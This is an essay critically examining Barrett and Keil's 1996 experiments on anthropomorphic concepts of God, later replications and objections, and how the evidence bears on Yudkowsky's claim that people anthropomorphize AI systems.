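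The coin-tossing comparison depends on confused students saying "yes" half the time, and their answers to the base items suggest that they didn't. They got 18.5% of these items wrong, or about eight of 44. Even if all eight mistakes were wrong "yes" answers, the students would have accepted only about 35% of the false base items, compared with 51% of the Uncomp items. That leaves an excess of at least 16 points to explain. The same calculation for the God group gives an excess of at least 35 points. Part of the excess could still be due to the Uncomp items sounding more like the stories. It seems reasonable to describe this result as "some anthropomorphism", but not as "strong" anthropomorphism.

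Yudkowsky's summary also makes the evidence about the computer look broader than it was. He mentions both answers and retellings, then says that subjects in the Uncomp condition "also" anthropomorphized. But nobody retold a story about Uncomp, so the only evidence about the computer comes from yes-or-no answers, which are weaker evidence than retellings.

### What the students believed about Uncomp

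Yudkowsky's "key result" is about people who "consciously believe an AI is unlike a human". The only evidence of what the Uncomp students believed is the quiz, which tested whether they had understood a description of an imaginary machine. It shows that they had the right information, but Barrett and Keil don't report asking them whether Uncomp was unlike a human.

A student who had listened carefully might well have said "in some ways". Uncomp is very unlike a human in where it is, how it senses things and how much it can attend to at once. But it has emotions and ethics, of a sort, and the United Nations built it to do good. It probably has emotions because the character who replaced God in the stories had to enjoy the smell of a gourmet dinner and appreciate a chef's disappointment. Yudkowsky quotes the part of the description about sensors and effectors but leaves out the programs for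 ethics and emotions. He also calls Uncomp "superintelligent", whereas Barrett and Keil call it a "super-computer". Their description gives Uncomp enormous reach and the ability to do many things at once, but not better reasoning than a person's.

So his sentence is too broad. The experiment shows that people who have just learned that a machine has no single location and no limits on its attention will sometimes remember a story as if the machine had a single location and limited attention. This doesn't settle whether the same happens with beliefs about what a machine wants, and a description that gives the machine emotions is poorly suited to testing that.

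The groups also differed in how long they had held their beliefs. Many students in the God group had presumably held theirs for years, which didn't protect them from the bias, while the Uncomp students had been given theirs by an experimenter a few minutes earlier. To matter for AI forecasts, Yudkowsky's claim has to cover people with settled views about machines, and neither group fits that description. He extends the claim to such people by combining the two results, which is a sensible guess, but Barrett and Keil didn't test it.

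### From Uncomp to other agents

Barrett and Keil's general conclusion is more favorable to Yudkowsky than their warning about substitutes might suggest. They write that anthropomorphism in following stories "is not restricted to God", and that people may treat other agents similarly whether or not they have come across them before. They are more cautious in the paper's opening summary, where they say only that the tendency "may be generalizable".

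Barrett and Keil leave open which agents the bias would extend to. People may understand anything with intentions by using a concept based on human beings, in which case they will go on picturing AI systems as human-like however much they learn about them. Or they may do this only with agents they understand vaguely, an idea that Barrett and Keil credit to Caporael, who wrote about anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism in 1986. In that case, the error should fade as people get to know a particular AI system, and would be worst for machines that don't exist yet, which are the ones Yudkowsky was writing about. Barrett and Keil also discuss the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie's theory that people process anything new or ambiguous as human until they have enough evidence against it. This theory would explain the Uncomp result, but they say that its central premise still needs empirical support.

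Data from fifteen students can't decide between these possibilities. They can show that the mistake happens with a machine, at least among young volunteers at one American university, but not how common it is in general or whether students who knew a lot about computers made it less often. Random assignment makes these students comparable to those in the God group. Barrett and Keil didn't test Uncomp again. When they next replaced God with invented characters, they used Mog, Beebo and Swek, who are not machines.

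A larger group wouldn't have solved every problem. Barrett and Keil included Uncomp to find out how far the stories themselves make a character seem human. They could work this out for God by subtracting one character's score from the other's, but they had no similar comparison for Uncomp. Some of the mistakes about Uncomp may come from a habit of picturing machines as people, and some from phrases that would have misled listeners about any character. The scores from Study 1B don't separate these two causes.

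## Did the wording of the stories produce the result?

In Barrett and Keil's stories, God watches, listens, responds, enjoys a smell and pushes a rock. The comparison with Uncomp did not show how much this wording encouraged students to picture a human-like character.

The psychologist Andrew Shtulman argued in 2008 that participants who reject a human-like God still have to accept one for the length of the story, just as they would have to accept a "looking, listening, helping teapot" in a story about one. Their answers about the teapot would follow from the story's premises and wouldn't show what they believed about teapots. Barlev (2017) quotes the passage in *How the mind builds evolutionarily new concepts*.

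Westh supports the objection with Keil's own earlier work on how children learn words. A preschool child who hears that "the Wug is asleep" can tell that a Wug might also be awake or hungry, and that it makes no sense for a Wug to last two minutes. If a child can infer this much about a Wug from one sentence, an adult could draw similar inferences about God from a sentence such as "God enjoyed the smell."

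Study 2 was Barrett and Keil's more thorough attempt to deal with the problem.

### The same test with the stories on the page

For Study 2, Barrett and Keil recruited 81 college students and randomly divided them into five groups of 16 or 17. All the students received the stories and the recall statements in print. They could take as long as they liked, look back at the story and change their answers. If the earlier mistakes had come from bad memory, they should now have disappeared.

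| Main character | Preparation | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | None | 46.1% |
| God | Instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| God | Freedom to think of God in any way | 62.2% |
| God | Survey on which readers rated God's properties | 76.6% |
| Super-agents | Written descriptions of the three beings | 92.5% |

The super-agents were Mog, Beebo and Swek, "beings from another dimension of existence". Mog has no location and no limits on its senses or attention. Beebo also has no location and can do any number of tasks at once. Swek can have a location if it wishes, but has no solid body and doesn't need senses to know what is going on. Barrett and Keil used three characters to make it easier to remember which properties belonged to which. Readers could check the descriptions at any point during the test.

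The survey group rated how much they agreed that God had the same properties. Barrett and Keil mixed in a few unrelated items to make the purpose less obvious, and told the group they could use their ratings during the test.

The super-agents group did significantly better than each of the other four. The survey group did significantly better than the Superman group, and no other differences among the five groups were significant. Only the survey and super-agents groups did significantly better than the students who had heard the stories about God on cassette in Study 1A.

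Barrett and Keil's data don't support their conclusion that readers treated God "no differently than Superman" unless the survey had prepared them. The God group scored 16 points higher than the Superman group, and with 16 readers in each, the published figures are compatible with a true difference of anything from about zero to 34 points. The study was too small to detect a moderate difference, so it can't rule one out.

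### Why the super-agents seemed to clear the stories

Barrett and Keil argue that if the sentences force readers to picture a human-like character, they should do so whether the character is called God or Mog. But the super-agents group got 85.6% of the God items right, against 92.6% of the base items, a difference of only about one and a half items out of 22. Barrett and Keil conclude that anthropomorphism "can be nearly erased" if readers keep the relevant properties in mind. They argue that anyone with a theologically correct idea of God already has these properties available, so readers who still make mistakes about God must be using a human-like idea of their own.

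The obvious objection is that the descriptions gave the super-agents group an unfair advantage. Barrett and Keil included a survey covering the same properties to address this. The survey group still scored 16 points lower, which they call "strong evidence" that readers were applying their own human-like concept of God. They also checked whether readers had rejected the properties. On average, readers agreed with the properties 80% of the time, and ten of the fifteen readers agreed with at least six of the seven.

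Readers who agreed with more of the properties didn't do noticeably better on the test. The correlation was .131, but it comes from only fourteen people, so it is weak evidence either way.

Barrett and Keil's use of the "radically different" group is less convincing. They say in advance that a large drop in mistakes in this group would suggest that people have a general bias towards a human-like God. There was no drop, and they cite this as a sign that the stories had very little influence. But the result fits the objection that the wording caused the mistakes at least as well as it fits their own view, because an instruction that left the wording unchanged might well fail to reduce those mistakes.

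### Descriptions, surveys and a missing group

Westh posted the first version of his reply online in December 2006, about three months after Yudkowsky's draft. He argues that the experiments don't support the conclusions that scholars of religion have drawn from them.

Westh mainly complains that Barrett and Keil refute a version of the objection that nobody should hold, in which the story alone determines how readers imagine the character. He defends a weaker version, in which the stories create a strong bias towards a human-like character but other information can outweigh it. On this view, the super-agents result is expected, because those readers were given written descriptions that explained how to interpret the stories.

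The descriptions support him. Barrett and Keil say they chose properties "that would lead to nonanthropomorphic responses in the recall task". Mog's description includes the line "it doesn't make sense to say Mog is at any particular place", which makes the answer to any statement about Mog arriving or leaving almost obvious. Swek, who has no limits on attention, "is never distracted". In the introduction, Barrett and Keil also ask readers to try to keep these characteristics in mind while they read. Readers of the stories about God had no comparable instruction, and even the survey group was only permitted to use their ratings.

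Westh's reply about the survey is that "a description is simply not the same as a series of questions", and this seems right. A student who ticks "agree" has given an opinion about God, but may still think that a story's author has a different God in mind. The description of Mog, by contrast, establishes how things work in the story.

Barrett and Keil could have tested this by giving another group the super-agent descriptions with God's name in them. If those readers had scored about 92%, the descriptions would have explained the super-agents' advantage. If they had stayed near 77%, there would have been much stronger evidence that people have a persistent human-like picture of God.

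Westh suspects that one process helped both the Uncomp group and the students who thought about theology first, partly because their adjusted accuracies are similar, at 60.2% and 54.9%. Barrett and Keil don't report an adjusted accuracy for the theology group, so the second figure is Westh's own. He seems to have divided the group's accuracy on God items by the God group's base accuracy. Barrett and Keil also don't report a test of the difference between the Uncomp and theology groups. The scores are similar, but two small groups can get similar scores for different reasons.

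### One sentence from the drowning story

Westh's best evidence is the sentence in which God rescues the drowning boy, because in ordinary English it strongly suggests that God answers one prayer at a time. Barrett and Keil say that God is just as likely to have helped the boy while still answering the other prayer, and Philosophy Talk's blogger also calls the stories neutral on this, but the sentence is neutral only when taken literally.

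Westh begins with the word "though" and quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*, in which it joins two facts when one might have been expected to prevent the other. Here the facts are that God "was answering another prayer" and that God soon helped the boy. The first could interfere with the second only if God were limited somehow. Westh thinks the limit must be that God is far away and needs time to travel. That is too specific, because "though" would be just as natural for a God with no location who could attend to only one prayer at a time. In either case, "though" is a strange word to use about a God without limits.

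The verb also matters, because "was answering" describes a task that takes time and is still going on, so a reader expects it to end. "In another part of the world" could describe where the other person was praying, which is harmless, or where God was answering, which gives God a location. Either way, the distance seems worth mentioning only if it might make the rescue harder. "When the boy started praying" means that the two prayers overlapped at the start, but the reader has to work out what had happened to the other prayer by the time God moved the rock.

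God then responds "before long", which implies a delay that an unlimited God wouldn't need, and the sentence has just given a reason for it. Westh suggests "after a while" or "three minutes later" as more neutral wording, but readers would still have to explain the delay. Finally, God frees the boy "by pushing one of the rocks", as a human rescuer would.

If a story said that a nurse was treating a patient on another floor when the bell rang, and that she came to the bedside before long, most readers would assume she had finished with the first patient. Nobody would call this a bias. Westh similarly says of the students that "they anthropomorphize God because they are competent language users".

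The other published stories contain similar hints. The crossword story opens with God helping an angel with the puzzle and ends, after the lost woman's rescue, with God helping the angel finish it. One God item says that God finished helping the angel after answering the woman's prayer. This follows the order of the story and would be true even if God had helped both of them at once, yet the answer key marks "yes" as wrong.

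In the airport story, the jet is so loud that the birds "couldn't even hear each other". The word "even" suggests that anyone farther away would have heard less, so the retellings in which God can't hear the birds are a little less spontaneous than they appear. The cave story also says that the woman woke and "saw no one", which would be an odd detail to include unless someone might have been there.

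The baby bird story has the least suggestive wording. God is aware of the girl's deed and pleased by it, without a "though" or a delay. Many students still mistakenly accepted the statement about God *seeing* the deed, so such hints can't explain every mistake.

### Was it the pressure of the task?

By the time Westh wrote, many scholars of religion had accepted another explanation. In his 1999 article, Barrett proposed that people fall back on a simple version of a concept when they have to draw inferences quickly. Westh calls this idea "cognitive pressure", a phrase the anthropologist Pascal Boyer used. Boyer wrote in 2001 that people give the theological version when they can monitor their answers, and the human-like version when the task "requires fast access".

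Westh objects that people made the mistakes even without time pressure. Haste might explain the results of Study 1, but there was no time limit for the readers in Study 2, the people who retold the stories in Study 3, or the participants in a follow-up Barrett published in 1998.

Any remaining pressure would have to come from stories being harder to think about than doctrine. Westh finds this implausible because four-year-olds tell and retell stories without any schooling, while abstract talk about God comes late and takes a lot of teaching. He admits this is "a crude argument".

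He also disputes Barrett's later claim that when the demands on participants in Study 2 "were grossly simplified, the errors disappeared". The errors nearly disappeared only for the super-agents. Readers who could think of God however they wished had the same printed stories and unlimited time, but their adjusted accuracy was 62.2%.

But Westh goes too far in treating the removal of the time limit as making no real difference. Adjusted accuracy for God rose from 45.1% in Study 1A to 62.2% in Study 2, which cuts the shortfall by almost a third. Barrett and Keil don't count this rise as significant, but they required stronger evidence for each comparison because they were making many. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which would pass the usual 5% test if it were the only comparison.

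The two groups took part in separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, haste and poor memory may well have caused some of the original mistakes, but they can't explain the mistakes people made with unlimited time and the story in front of them.

### Weighing the two accounts

Barrett and Keil infer from Study 2 that people anthropomorphize God while reading or hearing the story, not when they recall it later. But printing the stories also changes what a wrong "yes" means. A student who can look back at the text and still says that it includes God finishing the other prayer has judged that the wording says so, or nearly does, rather than forgotten what it said. Westh's account would predict that judgment.

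The spread of scores, on the other hand, supports Barrett and Keil. Superman is in one place at a time, so 46.1% is roughly how readers score when a character has human limits. Readers who thought of God in any way they wished scored about a third of the way from there to the super-agents group, and the survey group scored about two-thirds of the way. All of them read almost the same sentences, so the wording alone can't explain these differences. What readers had in mind must have mattered too.

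A later study supports the same conclusion. For *Relations between Gauḍīya Vaiṣṇava Devotional Practices and Implicit and Explicit Anthropomorphic Reasoning* (2016), Chilcott gave a story-comprehension task to 184 devotees of the Hindu god Krishna in West Bengal. The devotional practices aim at a personal relationship with Krishna, so people who practised more were expected to treat him as more human-like, but they treated him as slightly less human-like. The devotees all did the same task, so wording is a poor explanation for the differences between them. However, education and age predicted the answers better than practice did, and educated people may just be more careful readers.

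The most plausible explanation combines the two accounts. The stories suggest a human limit, and readers accept it unless they have something specific in mind that rules it out. It is still disputed whether the students already had a human-like picture of God before the story began, and Study 2 can't settle that.

Barrett and Keil have a fallback position. They write that following a story seems to make a human-like picture hard to avoid, and that this is more than "an uninteresting problem with the method", because people usually talk about God in the same way outside the laboratory. They ask whether Jews and Christians read the stories in the Bible like this too. (Oddly, they include the super-agents in this conclusion, a few pages after calling the remaining mistakes about them "negligible".)

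Westh similarly thinks that storytelling itself encourages human-like depictions of gods, and gives examples from outside the experiments. In their myths, the Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania describe their god EnkAi as living among people, but in their hymns they identify him with the sky or the earth. The ancient Babylonians treated the god Girra as literal fire in rituals and as a person in stories.

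If Westh is right, the experiments are still relevant to Yudkowsky's argument, since he is concerned with how people "visualize scenarios", and a scenario is a kind of story. But part of the error would then come from how the scenario is written. Describing an AI system as "wanting" or "deciding" things would encourage readers to picture a person, whatever they already believed about machines, and more careful wording should help.

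### The experiment nobody seems to have run

In a footnote, Westh proposes a direct test in which one group reads the original stories and another reads the same stories with the hints removed. He suggests using the set-up of Barrett's 1998 study, with printed stories and no time limit. If he is right, the second group should treat God as significantly less human-like. He doesn't expect the effect to disappear, because other features of storytelling probably contribute to it.

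This last qualification makes the test less decisive. Barrett and Keil claim only that the stories can't account for *all* of the anthropomorphism, so a modest drop in anthropomorphism would be consistent with both positions. The size of the drop would matter more than whether there was one.

Including a character with no description would also help. If readers gave an undescribed Mog human limits in the original stories but not in the reworded ones, the wording would be responsible. If they did so in both, they would be imagining a human-like character without being prompted, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

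Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, although it would be inexpensive to run. Barlev responded to the objection by replacing the stories with single sentences about God, which Christians judged as true or false. This method avoids the problem, but it can't measure how much of the 1996 result was due to phrases like "before long".

### What the chapter left out

Yudkowsky describes the recall task, the retellings and Uncomp, but doesn't mention Study 2. The omission hides evidence on both sides of his argument.

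The super-agent results count against him, because they suggest that people can avoid the error. The readers had only just learned about three very strange beings, yet they made few mistakes about them. Barrett and Keil warn that this doesn't show that training would let people do the same at normal speed, since Study 2 was "a slowed-down reading task". But someone forecasting what an AI will do also has time to think and can look things up, so forecasting is closer to Study 2 than to listening to a cassette.

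Mog's readers had a short, correct list of the properties that mattered. The forecaster has no such list, because nobody can write one for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky would say this is the situation he is worried about.

The Uncomp group did have a full description, but its adjusted accuracy was about 33 points below that of the super-agents group. The super-agents group had printed stories, unlimited time and descriptions to consult, and the characters in its stories had no machinery to imagine. Nobody can tell from these studies which difference mattered most, so the super-agents result doesn't show that people would do equally well if the character were a machine.

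The result of the "radically different" instruction supports Yudkowsky's claim. Readers asked to keep God's difference from humans in mind scored about six points lower than readers who could think of God however they liked, even though they had unlimited time and the story in front of them. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anything from about 22 points worse to 10 points better, so the instruction may have helped a little, but it can't have helped nearly as much as the descriptions of the super-agents seem to have. This result would have been better evidence for his claim than the Uncomp quiz, although it concerns God and not a computer.

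It still has two weaknesses. Barrett and Keil asked these readers to think of God as radically different from a human, which isn't the same as believing it. And a radically different being could still answer one prayer at a time, so a wrong "yes" didn't contradict the instruction. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky's, namely that believing a being is different in general isn't enough to stop people from applying human assumptions to it. A reader who knows only that God is radically different still has to guess which assumptions to drop, whereas Mog's readers could look them up.

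## Has the finding held for other believers and other methods?

Barrett and Keil tested young Americans using stories. If their result reflects something general about how people think, it should also appear among believers from other traditions and in experiments that don't use stories.

### Hindu gods and Christian images

Barrett (1998), in *Cognitive constraints on the Hindu concepts of the divine*, made the same comparison in northern India. Hindu residents answered questionnaires about Brahman, Shiva, Vishnu or Krishna and did a story task, and Barrett found "striking differences" in how the two sets of answers portrayed the gods. In his 2007 review, Barrett describes the American and Indian results together. Adults who denied that God has a location remembered stories in which God walked along a road. Adults who said that God can listen to any number of things at once remembered a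 loud noise stopping God from hearing something.

When Westh describes the two sets of results, he gives an adjusted accuracy of 45.1%, which is the score of the American students in Study 1A, not of the Hindu participants.

The Indian study stays close to the original method. Barrett's review treats the American and Indian experiments as a single design, with a Hindu god replacing God in the stories. The Indian study therefore helps test whether the result depends on an American or Christian upbringing. It doesn't test whether the result depends on the wording of the stories, because a story in which Shiva listens, responds and pushes things describes him in the same human terms as a story in which God does.

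The result also depends on which gods are tested. In Hindu stories, Krishna steals butter, herds cows and drives a chariot, so a devotee who remembers him walking along a road hardly contradicts any doctrine. Brahman is a stronger test, because many schools of Hindu philosophy describe Brahman as an ultimate reality without form or location. If people gave Brahman the same limits as Krishna, it would suggest that doctrine has little effect on the concept people use (or that people treat anything with a name as a person once it is the main character of a story). Barrett's 2007 summary groups the four gods together, so it doesn't show whether people did this.

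By 1998 Barrett had also changed his explanation of the mistakes. He attributed them to intuitions about all "intentional agents", meaning anything that acts for a purpose, rather than to a model of a human being specifically. On this account, a student who remembers God finishing one prayer before starting the next is applying expectations that would also fit a dog or a Martian, such as that an agent has a location and attends to one thing at a time. The student may not be picturing a man at all. Westh notes that scholars disagree about whether "anthropomorphism" is still the right word for this.

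If the expectations apply to every agent, they very probably extend to any machine that people see as acting for a purpose. But expectations that fit both a dog and a Martian don't include distinctively human traits, such as resentment or a sense of fairness, which are the sorts of traits Yudkowsky warns people against expecting from an AI.

Barrett and VanOrman also studied Christians. Their short article, *The Effects of Image-Use in Worship on God Concepts* (1996), concerns whether worshipping with images affects how people think of God. In his review, Barrett cites it among the experiments in which people professed one concept of God and used another, but he doesn't mention there whether the people who used images gave God more human limits. That comparison is interesting because if images in church make people think of God as more human-like, then some of that tendency is learned, and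 people who grew up in churches without images should show less of it.

Chilcott's study of Krishna devotees in West Bengal also suggests that upbringing and practice matter. Devotees who practised more treated Krishna as less human-like, though the effect was small. Chilcott thinks this is because their tradition emphasizes Krishna's non-human side to newcomers and outsiders, which may give devotees other knowledge to reason from when they follow a story. He came up with this explanation after the data had contradicted his hypothesis. If he is right, religious teaching can change the concept of a god that people reason with, as well as the one they profess.

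### Statements judged against the clock

Michael Barlev and his colleagues used a method without stories. They reasoned that if Christians have learned that God is everywhere but also keep their ordinary expectations about persons, the two should sometimes interfere with each other. Christians should then make more mistakes and answer more slowly on statements where doctrine and ordinary expectations disagree than on statements where they agree.

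Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied God*, wrote 52 such statements in sets of four. One set is about where God is:

| Statement | True of a person? | True of God, according to doctrine? |
|---|---|---|
| "God is able to be at my church and at other churches" | Yes | Yes |
| "God is never at my church nor is He at other churches" | No | No |
| "God is at my church when He is not at other churches" | Yes | No |
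| "God is at all times at my church and at other churches" | No | Yes |

Only the last two statements create a conflict. Other sets concern God's mind. In one, "God has beliefs that are true" creates no conflict, while "God has beliefs that are false" does, because people all have some false beliefs but the Christian God has none. Participants saw the statements one at a time in random order and pressed a key for "true" or "false", trying to be quick and accurate. Barlev and colleagues counted the doctrinal answer as correct.

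This design avoids two weaknesses of the 1996 recall task. A habit of saying "yes" when unsure can't make God look human-like, because it would help on one of the conflicting statements in each set and hurt on the other. Also, the 1996 students included atheists and agnostics, whereas Barlev and colleagues recruited only Christians who were at least slightly religious. The 127 people in the first experiment did profess the central doctrines of Christianity, averaging 2.44 on a questionnaire scored from –3 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement).

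They were slower and less accurate when doctrine and ordinary expectations disagreed, both for statements about God's mind and for statements about God's body or location. Barlev and colleagues calculated that the accuracy results for each kind of statement were over 300 times as likely if this conflict affects accuracy as if it doesn't.

They then repeated the experiment with students at the University of Hawaiʻi, after publicly registering what they would count as a successful replication. They measured only accuracy this time.

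| Accuracy of the 19 students in Hawaiʻi | Doctrine and ordinary expectations agree | Doctrine and ordinary expectations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about God's mind | 96.5% | 87.9% |
| Statements about God's body or location | 94.9% | 90.0% |

Nineteen students is a small sample, three fewer than planned, but the results met all the criteria the researchers had set. Earlier experiments by the same team, published in 2017 and 2018, used only statements about God's mind and found the same pattern among students and churchgoers in southern California. Some of the churchgoers had been religious all their lives, so decades of practice don't seem to remove the conflict.

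Half of the 52 statements created a conflict. The average student in Hawaiʻi got about three of these 26 wrong, and about one of the other 26. Conflict roughly tripled the number of mistakes, but believers still gave the doctrinal answer almost nine times out of ten when there was a conflict. In Study 1A of the 1996 paper, by contrast, students got 61% of the God items wrong.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. Barlev and colleagues excluded 36 of the 470 people across their four experiments because their answers looked like guesses, which partly explains the high accuracy. Their participants also knew they were answering questions about God, whereas the 1996 students thought they were remembering a story. Even so, someone who had read only the 1996 paper might expect Barlev's participants to depart from doctrine far more often than they did.

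The delay was modest too, at a little over 0.4 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ) in the first experiment. If the delays followed a bell curve, about a third of the participants would have shown no delay. Barlev and colleagues also point out that some people showed no sign of conflict, especially in their accuracy. They don't know whether those people think about God differently or are better at resolving the conflict.

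The 2019 paper also tested an idea from the psychologist Paul Bloom. Bloom argues that people naturally think of minds as separate from bodies, and so easily accept the idea of a God without a body. If he is right, Christians should have trouble with statements about God's mind but not with statements about God's body or location. The Christians in the study had trouble with both. This fits the 1996 results, in which many of the mistakes involved God being in a particular place.

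### Does this escape the wording objection?

Single sentences can mislead people, just as stories can. Barlev had expected Christians to find the statement "God can sometimes see what I'm doing" easy, but many of them called it false because they took "sometimes" to mean "only sometimes".

To check for problems like this, Barlev and colleagues gave 69 Christians a version of the task in which 36 of the 52 statements were about "my priest" instead of God. If statements about being at one church and not at others were just confusing to read, they should have caused trouble with a priest too. But on the priest statements about body and location, people were, if anything, slightly more accurate on the ones that had caused trouble with God. The same people still did worse on the conflicting statements among the 16 about God, so they weren't immune to the effect.

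The priest control tests accuracy on statements about the mind and on statements about body and location, but it tests speed only on the second kind. Only some of the statements about God's mind make sense for a priest (priests don't answer prayers), and those hadn't slowed people down in the earlier experiments even when they were about God, so the priest version had no delay to remove.

Some of the statements may also seem odd for reasons unrelated to persons. In one set, the statements that create no conflict are about whether God can occupy the space inside a church, and the ones that do are about the space inside a boulder. Christians often hear that God is present in church, but hardly ever that God is present in a rock. They might hesitate over the boulder because it is a strange thing to say about God, without thinking of human bodies at all. Replacing God with a priest doesn't test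 this explanation, because everybody knows that a priest can't fit inside a boulder. The set about two churches is less open to this explanation.

Apart from this, the design avoids Westh's objection, because the timed task has no narrative in which words like "though" or "before long" could suggest a human-like God. The statements that create a conflict also use almost the same words as those that don't, so a general hint that God is a person, such as the word "He", should affect both.

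Barlev and colleagues therefore have good evidence for the idea behind the story task, that believers keep their ordinary expectations about persons alongside doctrine. Their evidence doesn't resolve the problems with the 1996 scores themselves.

Barlev and colleagues also ran the task with 219 Christians who judged statements about God, Jesus or the Holy Spirit. All three groups had about the same degree of trouble with the conflicting statements. Jesus is a doubtful test because Christian doctrine gives him a human body, so a person who places him in a particular location may just be following doctrine. The Holy Spirit is a better test because an earlier study found that Christians think of it as the least person-like member of the Trinity. The evidence that conflict affected judgments about the Holy Spirit was strong for statements about its mind. It was weaker for accuracy on statements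 about its body or location, where the results were only about four times as probable if conflict has an effect as if it doesn't.

### Giving God a mind and giving God a human mind

Other researchers have asked people directly which human properties God has. These studies show that the concept people profess is less uniform than the near-unanimous questionnaire answers of 1996 suggest. They can't show whether people use a different concept when they aren't paying attention, because they measure only the professed one.

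In a 2016 study, Shtulman and Lindeman asked adults whether God has psychological properties (beliefs, desires, emotions), biological ones (breathing, ageing, having a heart) and physical ones (having weight). People gave God more of the psychological properties than the biological or physical ones, but they gave God some of those too. Hindus were more likely than Protestants to say God has bodily properties, which is another reason to be cautious about treating a Hindu's belief in a god with a body as a lapse from doctrine.

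Shtulman and Rattner found the same order among the undergraduates they surveyed. On average, students attributed to God 2.4 of the four psychological properties, such as thinking and talking, but only 0.9 of the four physical ones and 0.6 of the four biological ones. Individual totals ranged from none of the twelve properties to all twelve, with an average of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 3.1. Students who attributed more human properties to God also tended to interpret other religious ideas, such as angels, Satan, Heaven and Hell, more concretely.

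The students in this sample varied enormously in which human limits they said God has, so it is hard to explain all their responses in the same way. If a student openly says that God sits, sleeps and gets cold, a human-like God in a story task matches what that student professes. The clash that interested Barrett and Keil, between the God people profess and the God they imagine in a story, can only occur in people whose professed God lacks those limits.

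The choice of psychological properties also matters. Shaman, Saide and Richert (2018), in *Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God*, point out that beliefs and desires aren't specifically human, since people also attribute them to animals. They asked 341 students in southern California about more distinctively human traits, including whether God could forget things, get bored or have a pretend friend. They also asked three biological questions (such as whether God could get sick) and three physical ones (such as whether God could get wet in the rain). Students answered on a scale from –2 for "definitely no" to 2 for "definitely yes".

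With these questions, people no longer showed extra readiness to give God psychological properties. The average answer was –0.53 for the psychological questions, –0.64 for the biological ones and –0.38 for the physical ones. People readily give God a mind but are much less willing to give God the weaknesses of a human mind. Most Christians, Jews and Muslims consider it orthodox to believe that God has a mind, so this belief isn't a sign that they have lapsed into imagining God as human-like.

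All three averages are closer to the middle of the scale than to "definitely no". This may be partly because most of the questions are about what God *could* do. A student who believes God can do anything may feel obliged to admit that God could have a pretend friend.

Muslim students gave God fewer human properties overall than the other groups did, although there were only 34 of them. Students with no religious affiliation gave God the most human-like mind. Students who took part in religious activities more often gave God a less human-like mind (a correlation of –.39), which fits Chilcott's result for Krishna devotees, even though he used a story task. Shtulman and Lindeman, however, had found that more religious people gave God more human properties, both psychological and bodily. Shaman and colleagues think the choice of questions may explain the disagreement. That seems likely for the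 mental properties, because a devout person has good reason to say that God has intentions and feelings but to deny that God forgets.

In *How children and adults represent God's mind*, a 2016 research review, Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues accept that Barrett and Keil's stories may have led people towards a human-like God. They cite a 2009 brain-scan study as a way to avoid this problem. Uffe Schjoedt and colleagues scanned Danish Christians while they prayed in their own words, recited the Lord's Prayer, recited a nursery rhyme, or told Santa Claus what they wanted. Brain regions that people use to think about other people's minds were more active when participants prayed in their own words than during the other three tasks.

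Heiphetz and colleagues conclude that these Christians unknowingly represented God's mind as similar to a human one. But the result seems to show only that Christians who pray in earnest believe someone is listening and has thoughts about the request, and don't believe this about Santa Claus. That difference alone would explain the extra activity, even if they imagined a listener who never forgets, never gets distracted and has no location. The 1996 items were about a separate question, whether people imagine God as having human limits.

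They also describe a study by Nicholas Epley and colleagues that comes closer to Yudkowsky's worry about people putting themselves in another mind's place. The brain activity of its mostly religious participants suggested that they thought about God's views on matters such as abortion and same-sex marriage much as they thought about their own. This study concerns God's opinions instead of God's location, and a believer who infers God's opinions from their own is making the kind of inference Yudkowsky had in mind. But believers also try to form their opinions by asking what God wants, which could partly explain the resemblance.

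### Does the human picture come first?

Some psychologists have looked for an answer by testing young children, who have had less time to learn any doctrine. In one kind of experiment, a child learns that a cracker box contains rocks and then says what someone who hasn't looked inside would think it contains. Three-year-olds say "rocks" for everybody, including God, so they are right about God without understanding why. By age five, most children realize that their mother would be fooled, but Barrett reports that they still say God would know. A later study found the same with Mayan children in Mexico. Barrett concludes that children don't have to start with a human God and correct it later. In a 2010 study by Jonathan Lane and colleagues, however, children under five who had grasped that their mother could be ignorant thought the same of God. If that is right, children use a human model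 for a period and later learn to make an exception for God. Upbringing may also matter, since Shaman and colleagues cite research in which Muslim children didn't give God human-like traits. The evidence from children therefore doesn't establish that everyone begins with a human-like God.

Even if everyone did, adults might not return to that picture each time they think about God. A default is what people use when nothing pushes them in either direction, and both of the main methods push them. If Westh is right, the stories push readers towards a human-like character. The timed task pushes participants the other way, because they are asked for the doctrinal answer.

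Westh thinks people weigh the hints in a situation and use whichever concept fits best. The timed results are compatible with this, but they also show that the concept that fits worse doesn't go away, which he doesn't discuss. Ordinary expectations about persons interfered with the answers of committed Christians who were trying to give the doctrinal answer, even without a story to mislead them. This is the best-supported finding in this line of research. It has appeared in several groups of Christians, including the students in the preregistered replication, and the priest control makes it unlikely that confusing sentences explain most of it. Similar experiments have found the effect in science too, where adults who have learned the correct theory still have trouble with statements that contradict their earlier intuitions.

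There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that people always start from a human picture of God and add doctrine to it. The timed results would look much the same if both concepts became active at once and people usually answered according to doctrine. Barlev and colleagues doubt that the person model is less important for Jews than for Christians, but they leave the question open and cite a 2008 survey in which half of American Jews described God as an impersonal force and only a quarter as a person one can have a relationship with. Among Protestants, the figures were 19% and 72%. Their experiments included no Jews, Muslims or Hindus, and in the studies that did include Muslims and Hindus, results varied with tradition and practice.

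The weaker finding may be enough for Yudkowsky's purposes. The timed experiments support him more firmly than the study he cited if he means that knowing better doesn't make a person immune. But if he means that conscious belief makes little difference to how people think, they count against him, because believers answering quickly still got nearly nine in ten of the difficult statements right. He would also need people to show the same effect when thinking about machines, and none of these later experiments, the latest from 2019, replaced God with a machine as Barrett and Keil had done with Uncomp. Such a test would be easy to run. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, so researchers could ask people who know this to judge, as fast as they can, whether it has to finish talking to one user before it can answer another.

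## Do people who say machines are not human still respond to them as if they were?

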